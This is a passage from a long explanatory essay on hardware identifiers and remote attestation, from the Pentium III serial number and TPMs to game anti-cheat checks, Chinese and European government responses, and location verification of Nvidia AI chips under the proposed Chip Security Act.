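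These games use remote attestation. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) explains that checks run only on the player's PC can falsely report "all clear", so Microsoft's servers now verify the PC's security settings. Players have no equivalent of Schoen's owner override. Microsoft's Palladium never reached players, but the company now does this checking for Activision's game.

TechSpot reported in August 2025 that most players had come to accept anti-cheat software with deep access to their PCs, although the new rules effectively confined Call of Duty and its rival Battlefield 6 to Windows. That excludes the Steam Deck, a popular handheld PC that runs Linux. Activision says it wants to stop cheating, but the rules also shut out honest players who prefer Linux, the kind of exclusion Schoen had warned about. The two games' requirements differ, since Battlefield 6 requires Secure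 Boot but not a TPM, according to Overclock3D's *Call of Duty*.

A hardware ban can also affect the wrong person. In February 2026, Reid (2026) asked on a Microsoft support forum why a newly bought PC was banned from Fortnite, a game Reid had played only on a console, about six years earlier. This is one customer's account, and the ban may have had another cause. But Bradner's 1999 objection still applies, because a hardware ban applies to a machine, and PCs change hands.

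There are also limits to what players will accept. In May 2026 Riot posted a photograph of devices made for cheating and congratulated their owners on "a brand new $6k paperweight". Many people thought the company was disabling cheaters' PCs, and Windows Central described a "colossal" uproar. Riot had to explain that its software does not damage hardware or disable anyone's device.

A publisher could enforce a ban with a DAA pseudonym tied to its own name instead of a universal identifier. The pseudonym would let it recognise a banned PC without giving other companies a number they could match. But few players have asked for such a design, and the publishers' announcements focus on cheating rather than what a TPM might reveal to them.

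### A proposal that protest did stop

Google met much stronger resistance when it tried to bring attestation to the web. In May 2023 the Google engineer Ben Wiser and colleagues proposed Web Environment Integrity. A web page would request a token through the browser. An attester, usually part of the operating system, would sign a token attesting to the visitor's device and software, and the website would check the signature. Wiser's group planned to start with Chrome on Android.

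Google had a reasonable purpose. Websites already try to detect bots and fraud by collecting many small details about a visitor's device, a technique called fingerprinting. A signed token might detect them more reliably and reveal less about the visitor. But websites could also have used it to turn away people whose browser or operating system the attester did not approve, which is what Schoen had feared in 2003.

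Critics called Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal "DRM for websites", according to *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), a blog post quoting the journalist Thomas Claburn. By September, Chrome's status page listed "no active development", and an outside developer was asking whether users would at least be able to control the feature. On 2 November, Wiser (2023) announced that Google would drop the proposal "after carefully considering all your feedback" and remove its code from Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome.

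This is better evidence that protest works than anything Intel or Microsoft said about their retreats, because Google cited the feedback as its reason. A colleague who signed as Rick replied that Google had designed its public process for new web features to be "safe to fail". The proposal was also easy to abandon because no website depended on it yet.

The protest only kept one kind of check out of Chrome, the most popular browser. The secret keys stayed in phones, and Google kept Play Integrity, which lets apps check the phone they run on. Google also moved on to an experiment with web pages displayed inside Android apps. Apple had already shipped Private Access Tokens, a comparable scheme for the web, which Claburn thought less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's browser than Chrome.

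### Why some identities met so little resistance

The explanations below are inferred from these cases, which are too few to establish any of them. The successful chip identities often had several advantages at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

The type of buyer probably mattered most at the start. The Army and the owners of large server fleets wanted to identify their own machines, so they benefited from the identification themselves and didn't have to trust a website or film studio to behave well. Their orders also gave PC makers a reason to fit TPMs long before home users had any use for them.

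Restricted access partly explains why the PPIN caused so little controversy, since a website cannot simply request it. It explains less about the reactions to Palladium and Web Environment Integrity. Microsoft promised strong privacy protections for the first and Google for the second, but people protested against both because they feared being refused service.

Players may put up with more because they can see the benefit. Activision claimed that nearly 99% of matches in its October 2025 test were free of cheaters. It did not separate the TPM's contribution from that of its other methods, but a player who loses to fewer cheaters has some reason to tolerate the check. Web Environment Integrity would have directly benefited websites, while visitors with unusual software would have borne the risk.

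In 1999, too few PCs had a serial number for a shop to demand one, and Intel never solved this problem. Gradual introduction solved it for the TPM. Manufacturers had been selling PCs with TPM 2.0 for five years by the time Windows 11 required it, and game publishers could then build on Microsoft's requirement. There is no evidence that Microsoft planned this sequence from the beginning. A gradual start also doesn't guarantee success, since Google planned to begin with only one platform and still failed.

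Low resistance may also reflect a lack of alternatives. In 1999, buyers who disliked Intel's serial number could choose an AMD processor, which had none, and still run Windows and all their programs. Someone who rejects the TPM today can install Linux, but must give up Call of Duty and perhaps software needed for work. Sales and player numbers do not show how many people approve of the check and how many just want to play with their friends.

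## How China and European governments responded

China took firmer action against the Pentium III serial number than any American authority did. On 25 August 1999 the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, described a notice from the Ministry of Information Industry. According to Cao (1999), in *The Wolf Has Come*, the ministry had set these rules:

- Chinese PC makers had to disable the serial number, and all Pentium III machines in the country had to pass an inspection.
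- Government agencies, and bodies such as banks, tax offices, telecoms companies and the military, had to disable the number when they bought such a machine.
- Government computers with a Pentium III could not connect directly to the internet. Even with the number disabled, agencies could use them only on their own or on internal networks.

Ordinary Chinese buyers therefore got PCs with the serial number turned off, roughly as American customers of Dell or IBM had since February. The ministry did not consider that enough for its own officials. Intel spokesman Howard High told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the company could still sell Pentium III systems to the Chinese government if the number was off. He and the ministry may both have been right, because the ministry's notice restricted agencies' use of these machines but not their purchase.

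### Why the off switch was not enough

Relying on the Pentium III's off switch meant trusting Intel, which had designed it and was the only one that could know for certain whether there was another way to read the serial number. Chinese engineers could check that the CPUID instruction no longer returned the number, but they could not rule out an undocumented instruction that would. Intel's admissions that spring about deep sleep and the Dixon laptop chips also gave them little reason to rely on its assurances.

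If the switch fails on a disconnected computer, a hostile program might still read the serial number, but it could not send it to anyone outside. This protection lasts only as long as staff keep the computer disconnected and nobody carries the data out on a disk.

The serial number was only one of the suspected dangers. Cao wrote that Intel's chips and Microsoft's Windows, which most Chinese computers used, both had serious security shortcomings, and complained that Windows 98 sent information about users to Microsoft without their knowledge. Disabling the serial number would not have fixed these problems. Cao also reported that it was "strictly forbidden" to link any government office network to the internet. The rule for Pentium III machines was therefore less unusual than it sounded, and probably mattered most for computers outside those networks.

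Cao used the serial number to argue for a Chinese operating system. Such a system could have hidden the number at start-up, as Linux soon did, and would not have reported to Microsoft, but it could not have revealed what else the processor might do. Cao was more concerned that an enemy might shut down China's networks in a war, and claimed, without giving evidence, that the United States had disabled Iraqi computers with an "information bomb" during the Gulf War. Chinese developers had recently announced Red Flag Linux, a Chinese version of the free operating system, but Cao admitted that developing a domestic system would be "an arduous task".

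In June 1999 Wu Shizhong, who directed China's testing centre for information security products, told American diplomats that US companies could remove the encryption module from their products and let customers use a Chinese one, according to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China* (1999). He thought this might satisfy both Chinese buyers and US restrictions on encryption exports. China later did much the same with the security chip in PCs, substituting a Chinese one.

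### Four responses to a distrusted chip

A government that distrusts a foreign chip can disable the suspect feature, isolate the machines that contain it, set conditions for the supplier, or replace the chip with a product of its own. It can also combine these responses, as China did in 1999.

| Response | Example | What the government still has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | China's order to PC makers, 1999 | The supplier's off switch | Leaves the rest of the chip as it was |
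| Isolate | China's internet ban for government Pentium III machines, 1999 | Its own staff | The machines lose much of their usefulness |
| Set conditions | European demands about the TPM, from 2003 | The supplier, or whoever inspects its work | The supplier may refuse |
| Substitute | China's own security chips, from 2005 | Domestic manufacturers, and the makers of any foreign parts that remain | Costs years of work and may not fit foreign products |

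European governments mostly tried to set conditions. In 1999, however, an adviser to the European Parliament suggested something closer to a ban.

### The Leprévost paper

STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment unit, had asked for a study of encryption and electronic surveillance. Franck Leprévost of the Technical University of Berlin delivered it in April 1999 as *Development of Surveillance Technology and Risk of Abuse of Economic Information* (Leprévost, 1999). In a short section on the Pentium III, he concluded that companies or agencies could use its serial number for surveillance. Unlike an internet address, he noted, the number stayed the same if a customer changed providers or hid behind an intermediary.

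He proposed that the relevant committees of Parliament take three steps:

1. Ask American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, to explain their role in creating the serial number.
2. At the same time, commission independent experts to assess the risks of surveillance and of forged numbers, and to report as soon as possible.
3. If the results justified it, consider legal measures to keep chips with such numbers out of the computers of European citizens, companies and organisations.

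Leprévost offered no evidence that either agency had played a part. The question was less odd in context, because the same paper described how American companies had weakened the email encryption they sold abroad so that the NSA could read the messages. Still, a denial from the NSA would hardly have satisfied anyone who suspected it, so the expert review was the more useful proposal. Even in that proposal, Leprévost left open whether someone could copy a serial number, although Schneier had answered that question in January.

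The possible ban also covered "PSN-equivalent" chips. Depending on how lawmakers read that phrase, the ban might later have applied to the TPM, whose endorsement key is also unique and permanent.

The paper was Leprévost's advice to Parliament, not a parliamentary decision, and it carried a notice that it did not necessarily represent Parliament's views. He had deliberately written it from the standpoint most favourable to European interests. News reports blurred the distinction between the advice and Parliament's position. Computable, for example, wrote that the advisory panel itself wanted a detailed investigation. An English version of the paper appeared online on 24 November 1999, seven months after the date on the paper.

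It is unclear whether any committee took up the proposals. Looking back in 2004, Europe's data protection authorities mentioned the Pentium III's setbacks over privacy but no European measure against it. Leprévost had warned that the numbered chip might become a de facto standard in Europe "within the next few months" unless the Community acted quickly. But PC makers shipped their computers with the number switched off, and Intel dropped it from its next design, which left much less reason to legislate.

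### European conditions for the TPM

European officials had a better chance to influence the TPM because the industry was still writing the specification. In 2003 the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, met several times with the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). It gave its conclusions in the *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms*, which it adopted on 23 January 2004.

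The authorities thought researchers had learned from the Pentium III. They were pleased that the TCG had accepted several of their suggestions in TPM 1.2, and they welcomed direct anonymous attestation (DAA) as an improvement on the privacy CA, which might hold "huge amounts of authentication information" in one place. But the specification did not require applications to use DAA. Developers would choose between the two methods, so a film company could insist on a privacy CA, and customers who objected would have to go without the film.

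They also rejected the claim, which some TCG members made on their websites, that individuals were completely free to accept or refuse the technology. In an office, the employer owns the PC and decides. At home, people could still choose a PC without a TPM, but the authorities wondered how long that would last. Because so much of the industry supported the TPM, they thought it might become "a necessary feature to participate in the information society". That was a good forecast, though most home users did not notice until Windows 11 required a TPM.

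Two of their principles would have ruled out Intel's approach in 1999: protection should not depend on steps the user has to take, and a service should require no more security than the risk justifies. Opening a medical file online needs stronger checks than registering with a news site, so a website that required a permanent identifier for both would violate the second principle.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Reply to the European Article 29 Working Group report* (2004) is dated 6 February, two weeks after the report. The authorities had some influence because European law already bound anyone who processed personal data, including any privacy CA established in Europe. They told the TCG that it was responsible for its specifications, but they had much less influence over the chip's design because they were advising an industry group rather than licensing a product.

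The German government made more detailed demands. The German Government's *Comments on the TCG and NGSCB in the Field of Trusted Computing* (2003) came from the ministries of the interior and economics, after public and private hearings. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2004) summarised them point by point. The ministries wanted:

- a way to deactivate the TPM in hardware
- TPMs that generated keys such as the endorsement key inside the chip
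- safeguards to stop a certification authority linking a user's substitute keys
- competing certification authorities under government supervision
- certification by zero-knowledge proof, the method behind DAA
- no licence fees for non-commercial open-source projects
- no use of trusted computing to keep competitors out of the market

The demand about key generation addressed the risk that a factory loading keys into its chips could keep copies, which an off switch cannot prevent. The same concern later applied to Intel's EPID. The Stanford commentator noted that TPM 1.2 already offered, to some extent, both key generation inside the chip and zero-knowledge certification.

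Supervised authorities were a more awkward idea, because supervision might stop a company from misusing its records but would not reassure a citizen who feared the government. In the end, there were hardly any public privacy CAs to supervise or to compete with one another.

The ministries called for any copy protection built on the TPM to respect users' right to make private copies. The Stanford commentator doubted that German law gave users such a right for most protected works. The ministries did not ask for Seth Schoen's proposed owner override, which would have let owners choose what their PCs reported to others.

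Germany was also trying to profit from the technology. Its economics ministry funded research on open systems that used TPMs and commissioned a study, *Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie*, from Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues (2008). They ranked Germany among the leading countries in the field and expected every new device to have a TPM by 2015 at the latest. They feared that Germany might spend money too early, but also that it might hesitate and leave the profits to foreign companies. These hopes gave the government good reason to bargain over the TPM rather than ban it.

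### Germany, Windows 8 and TPM 2.0

In November 2012 the German interior ministry published a white paper on trusted computing and Secure Boot. FSFE (2012), the Free Software Foundation's sister organisation in Europe, welcomed it and quoted its main demands. The ministry demanded that owners be "in complete control" of the trusted computing features in their devices and that manufacturers deliver those features switched off. Owners who turned them on also had to be able to turn them off again without disturbing hardware and software that did not use them.

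These were only requests, and the following July Kirschner (2013), FSFE's German coordinator, wrote to Germany's consumer protection minister that manufacturers had not reacted. FSFE had urged the government to apply its own conditions when it bought computers, which would have given manufacturers a commercial reason to respond.

Microsoft, by contrast, wanted TPM 2.0 to be on by default. In August 2013 the news site Zeit Online reported on internal papers from the economics ministry. According to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013), the papers called trusted computing in this form unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure. Zeit Online also quoted the cryptographer Rüdiger Weis, who called the TPM a dream for the NSA. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had begun only weeks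 earlier, and Germany was about to hold an election.

On 21 August the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, responded with a statement that many people misreported. In its key sentence, the BSI denied that it was warning the public, German companies or the federal administration against using Windows 8. Members of an FSFE mailing list quoted that sentence in German in a discussion that Chris (2013) had started. Trent (2013), in *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?*, reproduced a machine translation that omitted the word "neither", so an English reader could easily take the denial for a warning.

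The BSI nevertheless criticised Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 for bringing "a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware used", as translated in emptywheel's *Not-So-Trusted Computing*. It said that a mistake by the manufacturer or the owner might stop a computer working, perhaps permanently, and that third parties might use the same mechanisms for sabotage. The BSI called this unacceptable for the federal administration and other users. It also said that the combination could make people safer if they could not or did not want to look after their own security and trusted the manufacturer to do it.

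The BSI did not mention the NSA, as emptywheel noted. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* pointed out that the German government had not said there was a backdoor, and Reuters (2013) added that the BSI had not specified how an owner would lose control. The agency also did not mention the endorsement key or tracking. The ministries' comments ten years earlier had included several demands about linking and identity, but the official German complaint was now about who controlled the machine.

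Trent thought the BSI had corrected the story, and he accused Zeit Online's reporter of "huge leaps of imagination". His accusation was fair as applied to the claims about foreign spies, but not to the ministry's objections, which the BSI largely repeated. Bernhard Reiter, whose company sometimes worked for the BSI, gave a better reading on the mailing list. He wrote that the agency's warning about particular risks was much narrower than a warning against Windows 8, but that its criticism was serious. By 28 August Microsoft had obtained a temporary court order against the Zeit Online article, and the site took the article down while it fought the order.

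Microsoft told Redmondmag that most users accept the default, so a TPM that was off by default would leave them less secure. Privacy groups had also cited users' acceptance of defaults in 1999, when they argued that Intel's serial number should be off. Microsoft added that PC makers could sell machines with the TPM disabled, and that owners could clear it for another operating system. This met only part of the German demand, because manufacturers would still decide whether to offer such machines.

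Some evidence suggests that the industry had stopped listening to governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* cited a Zeit Online report that German officials had tried to influence TPM 2.0 and been "simply rebuffed", and that someone at a meeting had said, "The NSA agrees." Nobody has named the speaker, and the TCG told Redmondmag that governments worldwide had contributed to its specifications. But Microsoft's 2016 certification rules support the claim that the officials were rebuffed, because they made "on" the TPM's default setting, the opposite of what the German white paper had asked for.

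The BSI later gave a concrete example of its complaint in *SiSyPHuS Win10*, a study of Windows 10. Its researchers set a TPM's owner password under Linux and then started Windows. Windows treated the TPM as untrustworthy because another operating system had taken ownership of it, and offered no way to enter the password manually. An owner who had set the password this way therefore could not use the chip's protected functions through Windows's ordinary settings.

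### China's own security chip

China had more power to enforce its wishes because its encryption rules determined who could sell a TPM. According to Büllingen and colleagues, one state office, OSCCA, chose which organisations could develop encryption products and which companies could manufacture them. Chinese companies and citizens could use only products it had licensed, and dealers could not sell foreign ones.

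*Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), slides from a conference in Washington that November, explains that the rules covered only products with encryption as their core function. Applying them to everything that contained encryption would have excluded most foreign computers.

 

The slides gave TPM chips as one example. An Intel processor could stay on sale because encryption is only a secondary function, but the TPM beside it could not be imported. According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, the Chinese authorities began to treat TPMs this way in 2007, which shut out foreign companies, even those with a subsidiary in China.

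At first, Chinese companies mostly replaced the supplier and kept the design. Büllingen and colleagues found three with a licence to sell TPMs:

- Lenovo introduced a chip in 2005 that was fully compatible with TPM 1.2.
- Sinosun's chip, from the same year, also followed the TCG's standard and worked with Intel's and Microsoft's products. Most PCs for the Chinese market that had such a chip used this one.
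- Jetway developed everything itself so that its products would be "truly trustable". Its chips were incompatible with the TCG's standard, and the researchers knew of no company that used them.

Buyers evidently valued compatibility, even in a market closed to foreign chips. Büllingen and colleagues estimated the Chinese market for "secure" PCs in 2008 at about five million machines, with 70% of demand from the public sector. They also reported a plan for all government offices and the military to use only trusted computing devices by 2010.

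By August 2007, substitution had gone far enough for the state-owned company Great Wall to introduce a PC in which every component was Chinese except the processor, the part that had caused the alarm in 1999. The PC had a Sinosun chip, a Chinese hard disk and an operating system adapted from Linux.

China also wrote its own standard for a chip called the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) defines it as a hardware module that provides cryptographic functions and has protected storage, a description that also fits a TPM. The most important difference is that TPM 1.2 relied on RSA, while the Chinese standards use SM2, a national algorithm for signatures and encryption that OSCCA published in 2010.

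The TCM kept the unique identity. Code of China's contents list for the Chinese standard includes commands to create a permanent endorsement key, to create one that can later be revoked, and to read the public half. Other commands create a "platform identity" and obtain a certificate for it, much as a TPM gets a substitute key from a privacy CA. China wanted Chinese companies to make the chip and Chinese officials to approve it, but it had never objected to computers having an identity.

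The two standards have since moved closer without merging. TPM 2.0 can work with several families of algorithms, including the Chinese ones, and Trusted Computing Group (2015) listed China among the countries that voted to make it an international standard. The vote did not open the Chinese market to foreign encryption products, which were still ruled out according to the slides from that November. But under the rules described in those slides, a certified chip could contain standard algorithms alongside the Chinese ones, so one chip could meet both standards.

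China's Encryption Law, which took effect in 2020, relaxed the rules on suppliers. Steptoe, an American law firm, concluded that foreign-invested companies would generally be able to make, sell and import commercial encryption without a specific licence. According to Inside Privacy, voluntary certification would replace compulsory approval for listed products, but the tests would follow Chinese standards, and some imports that might affect national security would still need a licence.

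Manufacturers still treat China as a special case. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* states that the built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China, but that customers there can install a TCM or a TPM on a separate card. China also still maintains its own standard, and a new edition, *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023), again builds on SM2.

### The 2024 call to review Intel

China found the processor much harder to replace than the security chip. In October 2024 Intel still had more than half the Chinese market for PC processors and an even larger share in servers, according to Zhu in *Cybersecurity Association of China warns of Intel chip risks*. That month the Cybersecurity Association of China, a national industry body, accused Intel of having "constantly harmed" China's security and interests while profiting from Chinese customers. It alleged that Intel's products were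 unreliable and had frequent vulnerabilities, that the company was indifferent to users' complaints, and that its remote management features allowed unauthorised monitoring.

The association recommended a security review of every Intel product on sale in China, but it could not order one, and its statement was not a government finding. Its concerns included remote management but not serial numbers. Remote management lets an administrator control a PC over a network, which helps companies with thousands of machines but alarms buyers who suspect that someone else could use it too.

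Intel could not easily answer such a charge by releasing an off switch, for the same reason that the ministry had not relied on one in 1999. A review would let Chinese experts inspect the chips, though they might miss something among billions of transistors. It would also give the government grounds to demand changes or restrict sales to its own agencies, while leaving it free to do nothing. Chinese regulators kept the same options open in 2025, when they asked Nvidia to explain the security of its AI chips.

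## AI chip identities and the first reactions to them

The H20, the chip that Chinese regulators asked Nvidia about in 2025, belonged to a generation of chips with a much stronger identity than the Pentium III's. Nvidia had added the identity so that customers could check the chips they were using. American lawmakers wanted to use chip identities to find out whether exported chips had ended up in China, and most reactions since then have been to that idea.

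### The key already in the chip

An Nvidia data-centre chip proves its identity much as a TPM does. Nvidia's documentation describes the following steps for chips from the Hopper generation of 2022 onward:

1. At the factory, Nvidia gives the chip a private key that no other chip has, and signs a certificate for the public half.
2. Each time the chip starts, it records hashes of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
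3. Somebody who wants to check the chip sends it a nonce.
4. The chip replies with a signed report containing the nonce and the hashes, together with a chain of certificates.
5. The verifier follows the chain upwards. An intermediate authority has signed the chip's certificate, a higher authority has signed the intermediate one's, and the chain ends at a root certificate that belongs to Nvidia.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with the values Nvidia has published for approved firmware.

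Customers can do the last two steps themselves or leave them to an Nvidia service.

The check mainly helps people who use chips they don't own. Before sending any patient records, a hospital that rents AI chips from a cloud company can verify that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their firmware. Schoen's owner override would have made this check useless, as it would a patient's check of a clinic's server.

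The attestation report doesn't show where the chip is, and the owner never has to request one. A legal mandate would add a duty to check each chip's location. Somebody would then have to keep a list of where each chip was supposed to be, which rules out anonymous attestation.

### Measuring distance by the speed of a reply

GPS cannot locate a chip inside a data centre because the signals are too weak to get through the walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to estimate the chip's location from how long it takes to reply to a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argued that software alone could do this fairly cheaply on existing kinds of chip.

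A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. For a round trip of 1 millisecond, the calculation is:

1 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 100 km

The chip is therefore within about 100 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because indirect cable routes, delays in network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign its answer all make it seem further away than it is.

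Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a landmark there receives the chip's answer in 5 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that the chip is in the right region, because it must be within 500 km, which rules out every part of China. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 4,000 km away or from one in Singapore on a busy network, so it only gives officials a reason to investigate.

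The method is also imprecise. A 500 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the check could not detect the chip's move to a different owner in Malaysia. American officials care less about such a move than about whether the chip has gone to China. Transformer notes that timing would not reveal a chip's exact location or the data it was processing.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

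Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is sponsoring the bill in the House of Representatives. On 28 June 2026 he proposed adding a 24-page version of it to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

This version covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, but only those designed or marketed for data centres. It exempts central processors, including the Pentium III's successors, and chips that mainly direct network traffic. It would impose no requirements on chips inside the United States.

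The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That means any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce names. Huizenga's text lists four kinds of mechanism:

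- regular audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company based in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

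Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Sending Commerce a declaration would be especially convenient for American cloud companies, which could do so for their data centres in Malaysia if they kept continuous control of the chips there. A neighbouring Malaysian company would have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable or accept inspections or signal checks.

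The act would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or shipping the chips to supply that information. Intel, by contrast, promised in 1999 not to keep a list of who had which processor.

If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have these deadlines:

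- 29 July 2027: report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose and what they would cost
- 27 September 2027: publish draft rules
- 31 December 2027: issue final rules and make the mechanisms compulsory for exports
- 31 December 2028: report on possible improvements, and again in each of the next three years

Commerce would then have up to two years after each assessment to make the improvements compulsory. It could waive any of the act's requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if other export controls could not deal with a large supply of untracked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

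### How the bill changed

The first version of the Chip Security Act was shorter and stricter. The Senate text on the US Congress website gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which fits inspections as well as features in the chip.

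*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Senate bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill would have required officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of certain chips after sale, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. Huizenga's version does not include this requirement.

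| | Senate bill as introduced, 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the requirement starts | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, including audits and company declarations |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for exporters | Commerce may include them in its rules |
| Later features to study | Include ways to change how a chip works | Include ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use |

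The requirement for reliable checks also changed slightly between March and June 2026. The House committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required them "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment requires them to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. If Commerce recommended only annual declarations, it could probably satisfy the amendment more easily than the committee's version.

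Rehman, who supports the bill's aim, also thought its deadlines were far too long given how fast AI was advancing, and wanted inspections to be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate defence bill would include the act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which limits chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which limits sales of chipmaking equipment.

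On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to be added to the defence bill, according to Faisal. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law within weeks. But Congress had not released the combined text when Faisal wrote on 4 December, and the final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

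### Whether location checks are worth the cost

The most detailed assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. They concluded that location verification was possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by giving officials leads and making smuggling more expensive. But they thought it had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention.

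The available methods were compared on whether others could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether officials could repeat it. Signal timing and physical inspections did better than inventory software, video inspections, and having owners mail chips in for inspection. Signal timing becomes cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, but it only raises suspicions that an inspector must then check.

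An example with invented figures shows why both are necessary. Suppose officials check 100,000 chips abroad once a day, and network faults make one compliant chip in 1,000 respond late. That would produce 100 false alarms a day. Repeating the check an hour later would clear most of them, but somebody would have to visit the chips that kept failing.

Estimates of the cost differ partly because they cover different things. Transformer cites research suggesting that the firmware update for Nvidia's chips might cost less than $1 million. CSET's researchers were considering a complete system, with landmark servers and inspectors. They also wanted one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

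The act follows some of their advice. They recommended letting companies try different methods at first, after which Commerce could choose the best or keep the flexible approach, and Huizenga's text allows this. But it also accepts a company's declaration alone, without any signal from the chip. Declarations cost little, but they do little to catch a company that is itself involved in smuggling.

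### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave a different account that November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster cosponsored the bill, so he had an interest in reporting this, but Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the interview, the company said it would use its own software to verify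 the location of some foreign customers' chips.

The association may still have had a point, because it speaks for many companies, and a small chip designer may have no software comparable to Nvidia's. But "infeasible" is a better objection to the 2025 bill than to the version the House committee passed in March 2026, because that version accepted on-site audits, which companies have long known how to do.

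Other critics worried about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. Attackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or even disable them. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer also warned of new vulnerabilities and of costs to trusted American companies. Hoefer preferred better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud services, and diplomacy.

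The risk depends on the mechanism. An audit adds nothing to the chip, while a timing check relies on software that answers outside messages, and such software can have flaws. Even if it had none, Commerce's record of chip locations would be an attractive target for spies. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only when it develops the later improvements.

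In August 2025, after some commentators and officials had suggested the more drastic step of adding kill switches to exported chips, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) also quotes the company's statement that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". This argument is strong against a hidden function that lets somebody take over or disable a chip, but weak against a published method of timing replies, which can't turn anything off.

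In *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics, the AI safety campaign group CAIS Action Fund said that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the text. In Huizenga's version, nothing in the act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofencing mechanism that restricts where a chip works. That clause does not prohibit such features, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers.

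No part of the Chip Security Act calls for a kill switch, as its supporters can fairly reply. But Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced AI chips would need a verified operating licence before they could connect. Whoever issues the licences could then keep a chip offline by refusing it one. This is some evidence for the fear that tracking would lead to control, although it comes from one congressman's plan and not from the act.

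### Fleet Intelligence stops being optional for some customers

In December 2025, Nvidia previewed its own monitoring software, which it presented as an optional service for customers. Data-centre operators would install the software themselves to watch for faults, overheating and wasted electricity. It could read information from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia promised that the software contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, and planned to publish its source code, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025).

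According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

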